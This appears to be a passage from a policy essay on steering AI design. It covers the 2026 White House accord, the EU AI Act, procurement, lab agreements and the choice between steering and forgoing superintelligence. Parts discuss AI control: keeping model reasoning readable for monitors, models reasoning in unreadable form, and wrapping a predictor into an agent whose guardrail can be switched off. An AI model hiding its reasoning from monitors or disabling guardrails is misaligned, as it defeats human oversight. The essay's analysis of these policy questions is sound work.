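The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the most prominent commitment of 2026, does not deal with AI's form. Six companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on a model's abilities and alignment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. A company could satisfy all four with a language model, a Scientist AI or a system that reasons in unreadable numbers. The accord creates no legal duties, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

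The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it is also mostly neutral about form. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever kind of model it is. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers must also keep a description of the model's architecture that regulators can request. The European Commission could find out that a company had adopted a design with hidden reasoning, but the Act does not forbid such a design.

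Two European provisions bear more directly on the form of AI. For high-risk uses such as hiring, the EU's AI Act requires systems that people can effectively oversee, which could exclude designs too opaque to supervise. These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lists transparency into a model's chain of thought as an example of a safety measure but does not require it.

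American law follows the same pattern. California's law on the most advanced models, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. A federal order of July 2025 told agencies to buy only language models whose output meets standards of truthfulness and political neutrality. So none of the main rules in force requires or forbids a particular variant of AI.

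That may be wise, since governments have an uneven record of picking which technologies will succeed. But rules about results would do little to help an approach as undeveloped as Scientist AI.

### How governments and companies could steer

Governments already use research funding to influence AI's form. The commitment to LawZero had been in preparation for months. In February, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation. Both countries also want to depend less on foreign technology, which could sustain the funding even if the research disappoints, much as local jobs protected the Clinch River reactor. Funding can also produce an alternative that no one uses. As in Arthur's example of the slow starter, helping a rival catch up costs more with each new user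 of the leading variant.

Public procurement could help with adoption. A government could require any agent it buys for sensitive work to produce readable reasoning that government inspectors can sample. The 2025 order on neutrality shows that governments are willing to attach conditions to AI purchases. Developers would seldom build a new kind of model for one buyer, but they might keep a feature they already know how to provide.

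An agreement among laboratories would deal with the three-and-a-half-month delay, because no signatory would fall behind the others. The accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They could make such an agreement at those meetings, just as the Southern railways may have used their price-fixing cartel to reach theirs. They would first need a common test of how much a model's reasoning reveals, or each could claim to comply by its own measure. A standards body or a government institute could supply that test.

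A law could then bind companies that refused to join the accord. Mascellino reports that the accord leaves open the option of making its measures law. A law would be most practical for something an inspector can measure, such as the share of test cases in which a monitor catches misbehaviour. A law requiring consequence-invariant training would be very hard to enforce.

### The case that it is too late

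Money is one reason to doubt that governments can steer AI at all. Anthropic alone reportedly has about 130 times as much cash as LeCun's company raised, and almost all of the leading laboratories' experience is with language models. A rival approach must compete with language models while they improve much faster than most subsidised technologies ever have.

Customers also want agents, and a safe predictor is easy to turn into one. A short program could list possible actions, ask a Scientist AI which would be most likely to achieve the owner's aim, carry that one out and repeat. The Scientist AI could answer honestly every time even if the aim was terrible. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees do not prevent this use, and LawZero is researching agents built on the predictor. The guardrail could still block harmful steps, but only if the owner left it on.

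Developers in many countries can also download capable models and modify them. One company's restraint does not bind the others, and a developer gains most from ignoring a rule when everyone else obeys it.

However, only a few companies can train the strongest models. Six signatures covered most of the leading American ones, even though one of the six signatories, Nvidia, mainly designs chips. Chip production is even more concentrated, as Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A government could attach conditions to the sale of those chips. But by counting someone's chips, it could learn roughly how much computation they can do, not whether they are using it for text prediction, reinforcement learning or something else.

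Developers also keep facing design choices. Within a few years they have had to decide whether to mix recurrent layers into transformers, whether to loop a model's layers and whether to let training rewards affect the model's written reasoning. People can influence each of these decisions without replacing language models. So although the pessimistic argument is convincing about replacing the whole approach soon, it is much less convincing about details that affect safety.

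### Steering compared with forgoing

Some people would prefer not to build the most advanced AI in any form, at least for now. Bengio supports both this and steering the form AI takes. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support.

Steering usually lets people keep most of a technology's benefit, but how much they keep depends on the variant. If an agent is worth 100 to a customer and a system that only gives predictions is worth 40, steering towards prediction loses the customer 60, which is closer to a ban than to the switch from one refrigerant to another. Steering towards readable reasoning might lose them only a few units.

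Forgoing the strongest AI models may be easier to enforce than steering how they are made, which is unusual. Nobody can train these models cheaply or secretly, because training them takes enormous data centres that use a great deal of electricity. An inspector could check a limit on the size of training runs more easily than a rule about how developers train. This advantage would shrink as computation got cheaper and smaller developers caught up. Strong demand for AI would also give states a large incentive to cheat.

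The two approaches can support each other. A temporary limit on the largest training runs would give projects such as LawZero more time, and a working Scientist AI would make a limit on agents easier to accept. If a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe, as Bostrom's self-replicating machines could, steering would also require a ban.

### Which choices remain most open

Whether models keep reasoning in text that people can read is the most open of these choices in late 2026. A few companies could preserve much of this readability by agreeing on a test and turning down some efficiency gains. But this choice may also be the first to close, because models that get better at predicting text can do more without writing anything, even if no developer intends this.

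A business can change how much autonomy it gives an AI agent at any time, for example by requiring the agent to ask before spending money. But thousands of businesses make that decision separately, and each gains from giving agents slightly more freedom. Rules for particular uses, such as requiring human approval for large payments, seem more likely to last than a general preference for tools over agents.

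Training methods are harder to change, because reinforcement learning produces abilities that customers pay for. Developers can improve the programs that check a model's work and keep rewards from shaping its written reasoning. Scientist AI requires them to stop rewarding results altogether. Agents would probably lose much of what they can currently do, and outsiders could hardly verify that a developer had done so.

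The overall approach is the least open to steering. Public money on the scale of LawZero's grant can sustain work on an alternative and pay for tests of whether its theory works in practice, but the leading laboratories are unlikely to abandon language models in response while those models keep improving. The laboratories would have a stronger reason to switch if a Scientist AI made better predictions than language models at similar cost, or if a serious accident made customers and governments willing to accept a less capable system.
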